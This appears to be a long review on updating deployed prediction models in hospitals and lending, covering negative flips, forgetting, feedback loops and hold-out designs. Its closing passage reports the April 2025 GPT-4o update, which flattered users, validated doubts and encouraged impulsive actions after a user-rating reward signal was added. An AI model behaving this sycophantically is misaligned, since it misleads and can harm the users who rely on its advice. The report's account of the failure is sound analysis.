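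*Domain-incremental white blood cell classification with privacy-aware continual learning* examined whether retrained models lose earlier abilities by training image models on four datasets in turn and measuring their accuracy on the first dataset after each round. Simple sequential training greatly reduced that accuracy. Methods designed to prevent forgetting made the drop smaller, but training on all four datasets together gave the highest accuracy.

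#### Chance differences between training runs

A neural network usually starts from random parameter values and receives its training data in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those disagreements were negative flips (images the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong), replacing one model with the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2% without improving accuracy. *ELODI* (2022), a later study of the same problem, reports negative flip rates of 4% to 5% for models with identical error rates.

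Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, looked for the same effect in predicted risks. They trained each of several models 100 times on 500 simulated patients and tested it on another 10,000. All the models had similar average accuracy. For patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%, they measured the range that held the middle 95% of a patient's predictions:

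| What changed between runs | Logistic regression | Two-layer neural network |
|---|---|---|
| The sample of training patients | 26 points | 49 points |
| Only the random seed | 0 points | 14 points |

The logistic regression used a method that always gives the same result on the same data. Miller and Blume describe the effect of the random seed as comparable to that of new training patients, but in this group the seed's effect was less than a third as large. With 5,000 training patients, the ranges for new samples fell to 8 and 15 points.

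A change in a patient's predicted risk turns an alert on or off only if the risk crosses the threshold. On data from a trial of heart attack treatments, the neural network's predictions varied most for high-risk patients, but most of these patients were so far above the 7% threshold that their classification stayed the same.

#### Changed data

Retraining can produce negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, even when the old data stay in the training set. Yan and colleagues doubled the number of training images per category, which lowered the error rate from 28.6% to 23.7%, but 4% of test images were still negative flips. When they instead increased the number of categories from 500 to 1,000, the negative flip rate on the original categories was 8%, because there were more wrong categories an image could be assigned to. A hospital that added new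 diagnoses to a model could see a similar effect.

### Methods for preserving earlier performance

#### Replay of old data

In replay, developers keep some old records and mix them with the new ones during training, so that training still penalizes errors on earlier patients. *From classical machine learning to emerging foundation models*, a 2026 review of cancer models, suggests choosing a reference group of past patients for this purpose. Privacy rules may prevent the hospital from keeping the records that replay needs.

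Replay also slows adaptation when the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. Suppose patients with a certain blood result used to have a 10% risk and now have a 20% risk. A model trained on equal numbers of old and new patients with that result will predict about 15%. Old records are least useful where concept drift has made their outcomes misleading in this way. They help most with conditions that have become rare but still look the same.

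#### Penalties on parameter change

Elastic weight consolidation discourages changes to the parameters that mattered most to the old model. As *HCLmNet*, a 2026 paper on predicting lung cancer survival, explains, the method estimates each parameter's importance from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's fit to the old data is to that parameter. Training then minimises

error on new data + λ × Σ F(θ − θ_old)²,

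where θ is a parameter's new value, θ_old its old value, F its importance and λ the overall strength of the penalty. The developers need old data to estimate F but can delete them afterwards.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, whose old value is 0, and the new data favour 1. Retraining minimises the error on the new data, (θ − 1)², plus a penalty for moving away from the old value, λFθ², where F estimates how important the parameter was to the old task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λF is 1, the parameter moves halfway, to 0.5. If λF is 9, it moves only to 0.1. A large penalty protects the model if the new data are a poor sample, but after concept drift, the most important parameters may be the ones that need to change.

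#### Distillation from the old model

In distillation, the new model learns to match both the correct answers and the old model's outputs. Ordinary distillation also copies the old model's mistakes, so Yan and colleagues developed focal distillation, which gives more weight to cases the old model got right. In their main test, those cases counted six times as much as the others.

With two models of the same design, focal distillation reduced the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Ordinary distillation reduced the negative flip rate less, to 3.90%, and raised the error rate more, to 31.12%. Giving more weight to the cases the old model got right did not always help, and at 21 times the weight of other cases, the negative flip rate rose to 6.94%, higher than with no treatment.

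The cost is clearer when the new model is better than the old one. Yan and colleagues also replaced a small network with a larger one. The published rates imply these results for every 10,000 images:

| | Ordinary training | Focal distillation |
|---|---|---|
| New errors | 489 | 292 |
| Old errors corrected | 928 | 663 |
| Total errors | 2,585 | 2,653 |

Focal distillation prevented 197 new errors but also prevented 265 corrections of old ones. That trade is worthwhile only if a new error does more harm than an old one left uncorrected.

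*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) combines distillation with an adjustment that preserves the old model's margins, or how clearly it preferred the right answer to the alternatives. On two image collections, the method substantially reduced negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, with competitive accuracy. However, developers must train an extra reference model and tune the adjustment for each dataset.

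#### Averaging several models

Yan and colleagues also averaged the outputs of 16 separately trained networks, which cancels out some of the chance differences between runs. When both the old and new versions were averaged this way, the negative flip rate was 1.70% and the error rate fell to about 26%. They consider this impractical for large online services because it requires 16 times as much computing, but a hospital that scores 10,000 admissions a year with a small model could probably do the extra computing.

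### Updates and the people who rely on them

A negative flip can do extra harm if staff have learned to trust the model on that kind of case. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game in which online workers judged whether objects were defective. An AI adviser was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that players could learn, such as always being wrong about blue squares. Players earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the answer computed, which was always right but earned nothing.

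Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised the adviser's accuracy to 85%. For some players the new version made no new errors, and the team's results improved. For others it failed on objects it had previously judged correctly, and the team did worse than with no update because players had to learn a new pattern of errors.

A player who knows the original pattern accepts advice on 80 objects out of 100 and earns $3.20. In the worst case, the new version's 15 errors all fall among those 80 objects. If the player still accepts the advice on all 80, the 65 correct answers earn $2.60 and the 15 wrong ones cost $2.40, so the player earns only 20 cents.

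Players in the game learned the outcome after every object. Nurses may wait hours or days to find out whether a patient deteriorates, and they have their own clinical judgement, so the game can't show how large the effect would be in a hospital. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises later user studies, which found that people often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. Telling users that the model has changed can help repair their trust after failures, but telling nurses which kinds of patients the new version handles worse would be more useful.

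Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. For the hospital's deteriorating patients, the new version gets 310 of those 350 answers right, so compatibility is 89%. In their experiments, they trained the old version on 200 examples and the new one on 5,000. With logistic regression, the AUROC for predicting deaths in hospital rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but compatibility was only 40%. For credit risk, compatibility was 66%.

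One study tried to improve compatibility by giving extra weight in training to cases the old version had got right. This worked at first with little loss of performance, but reaching high compatibility meant losing much more. When Yan and colleagues tried the same kind of weighting, it helped little on ImageNet. On a collection of wildlife photographs, it raised the negative flip rate, the share of cases the old model got right and the new one got wrong, from 7.8% to 11.1%.

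### Compatibility of rankings

Bansal's measure depends on the alert threshold, so a new threshold can make two versions look incompatible even if they rank patients identically. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, avoid this by comparing pairs of patients, one who had the outcome and one who did not. Rank-based compatibility is

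(pairs both versions order correctly) / (pairs the old version orders correctly).

The AUROCs of the old and new versions, A_old and A_new, guarantee only a minimum share of the pairs the old version ordered correctly that the new version will also order correctly. That minimum is (A_old + A_new − 1)/A_old. With an old AUROC of 0.75 and a new one of 0.80, it is 0.73, because the new version orders 20% of pairs wrongly and, in the worst case, the old version had ordered all of those pairs correctly.

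Ötles and colleagues trained models to predict deaths among 8,577 intensive care patients and repeated the experiment 40 times with different splits of the data. They measured compatibility, the share of patient pairs ordered correctly by the original model that the updated model also ordered correctly. Ordinary updates had an average compatibility of 0.947. Adding a penalty for newly misordered pairs raised it to 0.966, a gain of 0.019 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.035), so the share of correctly ordered pairs that the update reversed fell from 5.3% to 3.4%.

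The AUROC fell by 0.009, with an interval from a loss of 0.030 to a gain of 0.011. The team calls this no significant loss, but the data don't rule out a loss that would matter. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much compatibility is enough, and they didn't test whether clinicians work better with a more compatible model.

Bansal and colleagues used the same hospital database for their 40% result. The experiments used different sample sizes, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a shift in predicted risks relative to the threshold may explain much of the difference between them.

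#### When an update adds a new input

One group can be worse off even when compatibility across all pairs is high. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated adding laboratory results to a model that predicts which emergency patients will be admitted. They used 78,475 visits, and about one patient in six had no results three hours after arrival, when the model made its prediction. The table shows the share of admitted patients who were among the 20% of patients at highest predicted risk.

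| Version | Admitted patients without lab results | All admitted patients |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on the old inputs | 18.8% | 35.9% |
| Lab results added | 4.2% | 38.4% |
| Lab results added, separate thresholds | 18.7% | 38.1% |

The update caught more patients overall, but patients without lab results almost disappeared from the list, mainly because the model had learned to treat missing results as a sign of lower risk. At a second hospital, the share caught among untested patients fell from 22.6% to 4.9%.

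Training with a version of the penalty from Ötles and colleagues raised the 4.2% only to 11.3% and lowered the AUROC by 0.012. Holding the parameters for the old inputs close to those of the ordinary retrained model kept untested patients in nearly the same order among themselves. But the model caught only 6.4% of the untested patients who were admitted, because patients with lab results still moved ahead of them in the ranking.

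Separate thresholds worked much better. They reserved the same share of the list for untested patients as before the update and barely worsened the overall result. But the list included only 11.7% of untested Black patients who were admitted, compared with 14.2% after ordinary retraining. The study used old records, so it can show missed alerts but not whether patients were harmed.

### Repeated retraining in medicine

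The April 2026 diabetes study followed predictions through several rounds of retraining. Bilionis and colleagues divided the patients into six batches by date and compared four strategies. In one of their two tests, they set aside 10% of patients and ran every version on them, so changes in the results could not come from a change of test patients. These are the averages from the analysis that compared girls and boys:

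| Training data | AUROC | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|
| First batch only, no updates | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Latest batch | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Random sample of all past batches | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| All past batches | 0.65 | 0.07 |

Arbitrariness reflects how often models trained on resampled data disagree about the same case. The random sample, about the size of one batch, did almost as well as all the data. It probably included records from many more children than a single batch did, which supports replaying a varied sample of old cases when a hospital can't keep them all.

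Up to 7% of predictions changed between versions, but this figure includes changes in both directions, so it is not a negative flip rate. Unstable predictions were more common among older children than younger ones (4.2% versus 1.3%) and in lower-income families than higher-income ones (5.4% versus 3.6%).

The paper states that retraining on the latest batch consistently widened gaps between groups, but its averages don't fully support this. The gap in sensitivity between girls and boys was smallest with the latest batch, at 0.13, compared with 0.16 with all the data and 0.21 without updates.

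Ong and colleagues argue in their 2026 article on eye scans that academic medicine has no systematic science of retraining. They ask whether the choroid model could still outline healthy eyes after they retrained it on diseased ones, and how many labelled scans each stage of disease requires. They present both questions as research problems and give no measured answer to either. They recommend tracking every version and running regression tests, which repeat the same checks on each new version.

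Their article is an opinion piece with two case studies, so it can't show how common forgetting is. They also cite a study of breathing-tube placement on chest X-rays in which continual learning generalised best, followed by occasional fine-tuning and then the original locked model. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues also found that updating helped, but that training for too long caused forgetting. Retraining therefore risks forgetting, but a well-designed update can still improve on the old model.

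### When a negative flip is not a loss

Some negative flips happen only because the old version was lucky. Suppose 1,000 patients have a true risk exactly at the alert threshold of 20%, and each version independently flags a random half of them. Of the 200 who deteriorate, each version will catch about 100. The old version alone will catch about 50 of them (the negative flips), and the new version alone will catch about another 50, though neither version is better. Training can remove these flips only by making the new version copy the old one's arbitrary choices.

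Other flips appear only because the test labels are out of date. If a hospital has adopted a new definition of sepsis, the old model's answer may match the old label but be wrong today. A retrained model that follows the new definition will seem to have regressed on old test records. The hospital should relabel those records before counting flips.

A more accurate estimate can also cause a flip. In the emergency department study, 22.7% of patients without lab results were admitted. The ordinarily retrained model predicted an average risk of 33.9% for them, and the version with lab results predicted 26.7%. The update brought their average predicted risk closer to the actual admission rate, but it also dropped from the list most of the untested patients who needed admission.

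*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) adds that high compatibility can limit how well an update corrects for drift, and that developers may lack the true outcomes they need to measure it. A drifted model is a poor standard to preserve, and if the hospital forced its new version to agree with the old one on all 350 patients the old one caught, the new version might miss some of the 90 patients it had newly caught.

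For these reasons, zero negative flips is the wrong target, but the 40 new misses can still harm patients. If a new miss is as bad as an old one, the hospital should accept the update, because 50 fewer patients go undetected. It should refuse only if it counts each new miss as more than 2.25 (90/40) times as bad. That weighting could be reasonable if the new misses are among the most severe cases, or if nurses have stopped checking those patients because the old model was reliable.

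To help separate chance from a lasting loss, the hospital could train the new version ten times with different random seeds. If nearly all ten models miss the same patient, the cause is probably the data or the training method. If only one or two do, averaging the models may solve the problem.

### Tests that would reveal harmful flips

#### Paired case comparison

The hospital should run both versions on the same patients and count the cases on which they disagree. Neither version should have been trained on these patients, since that would give it an unfair advantage. Suppose 18% of deteriorating patients are caught only by the retrained version and 8% only by the old one. To have an 80% chance of showing that the retrained version catches more, the hospital would need about 200 deteriorating patients, or nearly five months of admissions. Testing each version on different patients would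 take about 590 deteriorating patients.

Measuring the number of new misses takes longer. The 95% interval around a negative flip rate of 8% is about 6% to 11% with a full year's 500 deteriorating patients, and about 4% to 14% with three months of patients. Clinicians should also read the records of the new misses, because even 40 cases may show an obvious pattern, such as most of the patients having just had surgery. A non-inferiority margin on overall sensitivity would not detect this, since the new version is ten points better.

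#### Subgroup floors

A subgroup floor is the minimum sensitivity that the new version must reach in each important group. If the floor is 65% and the true sensitivity is 80%, the hospital needs about 55 deteriorating patients from that group for an 80% chance of showing that the new version is above the floor. If the true sensitivity is 75%, it needs about 130. A group that makes up a tenth of deteriorating patients has only 50 such patients a year.

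Small groups of patients will often have too few cases to show whether retraining made a model worse for them. When Siddappa and colleagues tested the prediction of intensive care or death on the most recent visits, only five critically ill patients had no lab results. For such groups, a hospital shouldn't treat a lack of detected harm as a pass. It can pool cases with other hospitals or keep the old version in use until it has more evidence.

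#### Fixed critical cases

The hospital can also keep a set of cases that every version must get right, such as clear examples of rare but deadly conditions. Clinicians should choose cases well above the alert threshold, so that a miss is unlikely to be due to chance, and update the labels when definitions change. A single failure should block the release until someone has investigated it.

A set of 50 cases is enough to catch a version that has completely lost the ability to recognize a condition, if the set includes it. It is weak evidence about smaller losses, because a version that gets all 50 right could still miss up to about 6% of similar patients. Developers who see the cases repeatedly may also tune the model to them, so the hospital should keep some hidden and replace others regularly.

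## Whether data from a deployed model can be trusted

Regression tests and most drift alarms compare a model's predictions with what later happened to patients. But when staff act on the predictions, they can change those outcomes. If a correct warning leads staff to treat a patient and prevent the predicted deterioration, the patient's record looks the same as if the warning had been a false alarm.

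Suppose 200 patients share a pattern of test results, and half of them would deteriorate without extra treatment. The model gives each a 50% risk and raises an alert. Treatment prevents 60 of the 100 deteriorations, so the records contain 40 where the model predicted 100. A version retrained on these records would give such patients a 20% risk. If the hospital's alert threshold is 25%, nurses will get no alert for 200 similar patients next year, and 100 of them will deteriorate unless someone notices them without an alert. Retraining on that year alone would bring back the 50% estimate and the alerts, and the cycle could repeat.

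### How success can look like drift

The hospital's earlier figures assumed that somebody knew which patients would have deteriorated without treatment. Hospital records don't contain that information. If treatment saves 60% of the deteriorating patients whom the model flags at launch, a year of results looks like this:

| | True performance | Performance according to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 500 | 260 |
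| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 62% |
| Specificity | 90% | 88% |
| Share of alerts followed by deterioration | 30% | 12% |

The model works exactly as well as it did at launch, but its apparent sensitivity is lower than the drifted model's true sensitivity of 70%.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes a simulation of this effect that the team first reported in 2025. They took a published model based on hospital records and simulated treating the patients it flagged. Some of these treatments prevented the outcome. As treatment became more common and more effective, the measured AUROC fell significantly, although the model's predictions had not changed. In further simulations, the model raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points. The measured sensitivity was then off by about 40% of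 its true value, and the share of correct alerts by about 65%. A hospital that took these figures at face value might replace or abandon a model whose measured performance fell because its alerts led to effective treatment.

### Losses after retraining

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated what happens when developers train on such records in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023. They used 130,000 intensive care admissions from a Boston hospital and five Mount Sinai facilities in New York. For some patients whom a model had correctly flagged, they changed the recorded outcome as if staff had prevented it. They tested scenarios in which between 5% and 75% of correct alerts prevented the outcome, and set the threshold after each update to catch 90% of cases.

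The table gives each published loss as a percentage of the original value, as summarised in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

| Scenario | Loss |
|---|---|
| A model that predicts death is retrained once on records from its own use | 9% to 39% of specificity |
| Developers build a model that predicts death after a kidney-injury model has been in use | 8% to 15% of specificity |
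| Both models run at once, and acting on one prediction makes the other out of date | 1% to 28% of accuracy |

The second scenario matters even to a hospital that has never retrained a model. Preventing a kidney injury can also prevent a death, so using a model that predicts kidney injury changes the records used to train a later model that predicts death. In the Mount Sinai data, 404 of 1,074 deaths followed a kidney injury. When 5% of correct kidney alerts prevented the injury, 18 of those deaths disappeared from the training data, and when half did, 185 disappeared. The new model's AUROC hardly changed, but its specificity fell from 63% to 58% at the lower rate and to 54% at the higher one.

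In the retraining scenario, even the lowest rate seriously degraded the model. After one round in which 5% of correct alerts prevented a death, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 44% to 27%. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 60% when the model's use had no effect, 48% at the 5% rate and 41% at the 50% rate, so the first 5% reduced specificity more than the increase from 5% to 50% did.

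This pattern may result from the simulation's further assumption that staff neglected 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly called safe, and that those patients died. With 10,000 patients, 500 expected deaths and a specificity of 44%, neglect would add about 42 deaths, while successful alerts at the 5% rate would prevent only about 23. Deaths among low-risk patients are especially damaging when the model must catch 90% of all deaths, because the threshold has to fall a long way to include them. Vaid and colleagues state that retraining impairs a model even without neglect, but their main figures include neglect.

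Evidence from a model in real use suggests smaller losses. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) examined CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then used the results to choose settings for a retraining simulation. The setting closest to their findings assumed that about 10% of correct alerts saved the patient. Each retraining lowered the AUROC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over repeated rounds. The study is a conference poster about one hospital, but it estimated how often alerts work from observation, whereas Vaid and colleagues had to try a range of assumed values.

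### Wrong predictions that come true

The opposite error, in which a model appears more accurate than it is, can occur when its predictions lead staff to withhold treatment. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which patients are too ill to benefit from intensive care. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would die whatever staff did. The model flags 80 of them and 90 others who would survive with treatment. If 30 of those 90 die because staff withhold it, the records contain 130 deaths, 110 of which the model predicted. The 30 avoidable deaths raise the model's apparent sensitivity from 80% to 85% and the share of its flags that appear correct from 47% to 65%.

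In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) studied repeated retraining on such records. They used about 31,000 intensive care stays to train models that predict death within 48 hours, and updated the models each year. The main experiments recorded every false alarm as a death, to represent a worst case in which staff always follow the model and the patient always dies. Each update then reinforced the errors of the previous version. Performance measured against the corrupted records could look stable or even improve while actual performance was falling.

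Their results bear on several choices the hospital makes when it retrains:

- A threshold chosen for the best initial score gave a false alarm rate of 19%. A threshold with a 9% rate started slightly worse but led to better models in later years.
- With a false alarm rate of 20%, a network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, because it could fit the false labels more closely. Without corrupted labels, the network eventually did better.
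- Frequent updates did no more harm than occasional ones when developers kept all the old data. When they kept only a recent window, frequent updates were significantly worse.

The last result complicates the case for retraining on recent data, because a short training window excludes the records from before deployment, the only ones the model cannot have influenced.

A treatment rule can prevent a hospital from collecting the data that would show the rule is wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a treatment in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to a patient's blood. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, and its model predicts 9% for people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. These patients die without ECMO,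 and the model, retrained on their outcomes, then predicts 0%. If ECMO has meanwhile improved enough to save some of them, the hospital won't find out.

### When good discrimination hides harm

A model can cause harm even if it is accurate and never retrained. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the better prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most from it.

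In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Survival is 60% for slow-growing tumours with or without treatment, and for fast-growing tumours it is 40% with treatment and 20% without. The new policy withholds treatment from patients with fast-growing tumours, so 20 more of them die. The survival gap between the two groups also widens, which raises the model's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.71, and a monitoring team would report this as an improvement.

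van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC means in a simple case, where the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups.

| Before the model | With the model | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | Treat high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
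| Treat no one | Treat patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |

The warning model resembles the first row, so a falling AUROC may be good news. However, the table applies only if the mix of patients is the same before and after deployment. A hospital that suspects drift can't assume this, so it can't use the table to decide whether the alarm is real.

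Stable calibration isn't reassuring either. The same paper proves that if a model is perfectly calibrated both on the original data and after staff start using it to choose treatments, then either patients get the same treatment as before or the changes in treatment have no effect on the outcome. Real calibration is never perfect, so a good calibration plot doesn't show that a model is useless, but the hospital still needs evidence about patients' outcomes as well as about predictions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise the regulators' principles for predetermined change control plans because the monitoring described in those principles seems to focus on predictive performance.

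### Missing outcomes in lending

A lender's decisions usually hide outcomes rather than change them, because the lender learns whether accepted applicants repay but not whether rejected ones would have. Rising defaults among accepted applicants are real evidence of trouble, but the records don't show when the model rejects people who would have repaid. A lender could therefore keep rejecting a group for years after its finances improved without triggering any alarm.

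Retraining on accepted applicants alone can also make the model too generous. Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same weak credit file. Loan officers interview them and accept the 200 who seem most reliable, of whom 20 default. Of the 800 they reject, 200 would have defaulted. The true default rate for all 1,000 is 22%, but the rate in the training data is 10%. If the lender's cut-off is a predicted default rate of 12%, the retrained model will accept all 1,000, and the lender will have 220 defaults instead of 20.

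Methods for estimating the missing outcomes are called reject inference. Each replaces the missing data with an assumption.

| Method | Assumption | Estimated default rate for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Give accepted applicants more weight to stand in for similar rejected ones | People with the same recorded inputs default equally often, whether accepted or rejected | 10% |
| Apply a multiplier, here 1.5 | Rejected applicants default 1.5 times as often as similar accepted ones | 14% |
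| Count every rejected applicant as a default | The lender never rejects anyone who would repay | 82% |
| Use records from other lenders | A loan elsewhere shows how this lender's loan would have gone | Depends on the records |
| Model the selection process | Unrecorded reasons for acceptance and default are related in a specified way | Depends on the specification |

None of the first three estimates is close to 22%, and the accepted applicants' records alone can't show which is nearest. Counting every rejection as a default is the most dangerous choice for a lender that retrains often, because it turns the old model's mistakes into labels, as in the simulations by Adam and colleagues. Adam and colleagues also tested three methods of finding corrupted labels on a credit dataset of 1,000 people, and none did better than chance.

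### Ways to get trustworthy data

#### Recording what staff did

Vaid and colleagues recommend recording how and when predictions influence care, since most other remedies need this information. Of 100 CHARTwatch alerts, clinicians had already expected 36, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. An alert they disagreed with is less likely to have changed the outcome. Answering a similar question about each of the hospital's 1,350 alerts a year would take about 11 hours of staff time, at 30 seconds per alert. The answers would help identify doubtful outcomes, but not what would have happened without treatment.

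The hospital also has to decide what to do with the doubtful records. Colacci and colleagues removed flagged patients who had no event, and found that this may reduce the bias. In the hospital example, this rule would remove the 240 patients whom treatment saved, but also 950 ordinary false alarms. Only the 160 flagged patients who deteriorated would remain, so a model trained on that year alone would learn that all such patients deteriorate. Older records in the training set would dilute this error. Adam and colleagues got their best results on the intensive care data by removing all flagged patients, but this discards most of the cases a warning model needs to learn from.

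Vaid and colleagues tried removing patients whose care a prediction had changed, and separately tried adding an input that marked them. Neither fully restored performance, and models tended to rely too heavily on the added input. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a 2026 paper, suggests the milder approach of giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Like removing patients, this leaves less data to learn from.

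#### Holding the model back at random

A hospital can withhold the model's output for a random share of patients and use their outcomes for monitoring and retraining. Staff still start treatment for these patients on their own initiative, so the outcomes show the risk under ordinary care.

Suppose the hospital holds out 10% of admissions, including 50 patients who would deteriorate without treatment. The model would have caught 40 of them, and unaided staff catch 32. If treatment saves 60% of those caught, the hold-out leads to about five extra deteriorations a year. It also records only about 31 events, since staff save 19 of the 50. As the suicide-score study found, a full refit on so few cases can do worse than an intercept correction. To collect 100 events in a year, the hospital would have to hold out about a third of its patients, resulting in about 16 extra deteriorations.

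Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, study how large the group should be. A larger one gives a better updated model but leaves more people without its help. They prove that this approach can keep the total cost from growing faster than N^(2/3), where N is the size of the population. A simple version of the trade-off gives the same rate. If n people are held out and the average error cost for everyone else shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the total cost is roughly

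an + bN/√n,

where a and b are constants. The best n is then proportional to N^(2/3), and so is the total. A population eight times as large needs a hold-out only four times as large, so the burden per person halves. Large health systems, or several hospitals sharing a model, can therefore afford this more easily than one hospital can.

Ansari and colleagues object that once a model is part of normal care, withholding it may put patients at risk or unfairly deprive them of attention. This objection is strongest when the model clearly helps. After a serious drift alarm, nobody may know whether it still does, so a temporary hold-out is easier to defend. An ethics committee could also exclude the highest-risk patients from the hold-out, but the hospital would then have no clean data about them.

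Randomising whole wards or teams is often more practical than randomising individual patients, because nurses can't easily ignore the model for one patient and use it for the next. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider such a trial the best way to find out whether a model improves outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that it may be costly and take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

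#### Accepting a few applicants at random

A lender can do the equivalent by approving a random sample of people it would normally reject. In the example, it could accept 40 of the 800. About ten would default, giving an estimated default rate of 25% with a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 40%. That estimate is imprecise but enough to show that 10% is too low. If each default costs €5,000 and each repaid loan earns €500, the lender would lose about €35,000 on the experiment, far less than by accepting everyone.

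The lender's experiment raises a different ethical problem from the hospital's, because it gives people a loan they asked for but may hurt them if they can't repay. A default can damage a borrower's credit record for years, and lenders in many countries must check that a loan is affordable. The lender can reduce the harm by offering small loans, sampling mostly from applicants just below the cut-off and excluding anyone who fails the affordability check. It will then learn little about applicants far below the cut-off.

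#### Causal adjustment

Ansari and colleagues estimate how many events the model prevented and add them back. For sensitivity, their correction amounts to

1 − missed events / (recorded events + prevented events).

In the hospital example, this is 1 − 100/(260 + 240), or 80%, which is correct. But the hospital has to estimate the 240 from the effect of treatment and how much more often staff treat patients than they did before the model. The corrected sensitivity is 76% if its estimate is 150 and 84% if it is 350. That range is almost as wide as the ten-point decline the hospital wants to detect.

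In simulations, the correction produced estimates close to the true values. It assumes that the team has accounted for every factor that affects both treatment and outcome, which no test can confirm. It also assumes that the model makes one prediction per patient and influences staff only through alerts, so it doesn't suit a warning model that updates its score every hour. Simply adding treatment as an input to the model can make things worse, because sicker patients get more treatment and the model may learn that treatment is a sign of danger.

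### When to leave the model unchanged

The hospital should hesitate to retrain if the apparent decline is limited to flagged patients, staff act on most alerts, and effective treatment exists. A smaller update, such as an intercept correction, is no safer in this case. If the model predicted 500 events and 260 occurred, the correction would cut everyone's predicted odds by about half, including those of patients whose care the model never affected.

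Unflagged patients provide a better check. Ansari and colleagues show that successful treatment doesn't bias the share of unflagged patients who deteriorate, provided that the model affects care only through its alerts. At launch, 100 of the hospital's 8,650 unflagged patients (1.2%) deteriorate. After the drift in the original example, 150 of 8,225 (1.8%) do. If flagged patients do better than predicted while the share stays near 1.2%, successful treatment is the likelier explanation, and the hospital should leave the model alone. The check is slow because the difference is only about four patients a month. A sicker population or neglect of unflagged patients can also raise the share.

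Real drift and better treatment can also cancel each other out in the recorded events. Suppose the number of patients who would deteriorate without treatment rises from 500 to 600, the model still flags 80% of them, and better treatment now saves 71% of those it flags instead of 60%. The hospital still records about 260 events, so an alarm based on the total would not go off. Tests that compare only the inputs might still detect the change.

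The problem is much smaller when acting on a prediction can't change the outcome being predicted. Vaid and colleagues note that a diagnostic model's labels don't have this problem, because treatment can't change whether a patient had the disease when the model made its prediction. A model used only to plan beds, like the one in Perth, probably has little effect on which children need admission. It is reasonable to retrain such models on recent data. Before a hospital can safely retrain a warning model whose alerts prevent the outcome, it needs recent cases that the alerts did not influence. These can come from a hold-out or from silent scoring during a halt.

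## Updating, rolling back and halting frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, often have no outcomes to check the models' answers against. A hospital eventually learns whether each patient deteriorated, but when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job, nobody records whether the answer was good.

People use the same frontier model to write software, check contracts and ask about chest pain, so it has no single intended use to test it against, and no list of tests covers everything it does. Its parameters, or weights, stay fixed until the developer replaces them, so a sudden change in behaviour usually comes from an update. Drift in the inputs still matters, though. In 2025, OpenAI noticed that more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. That change makes a tendency to flatter more dangerous,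 even if the model is no more flattering than before.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this behaviour to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, gives a fuller account.

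OpenAI updates a model by training it on good example answers and then using reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

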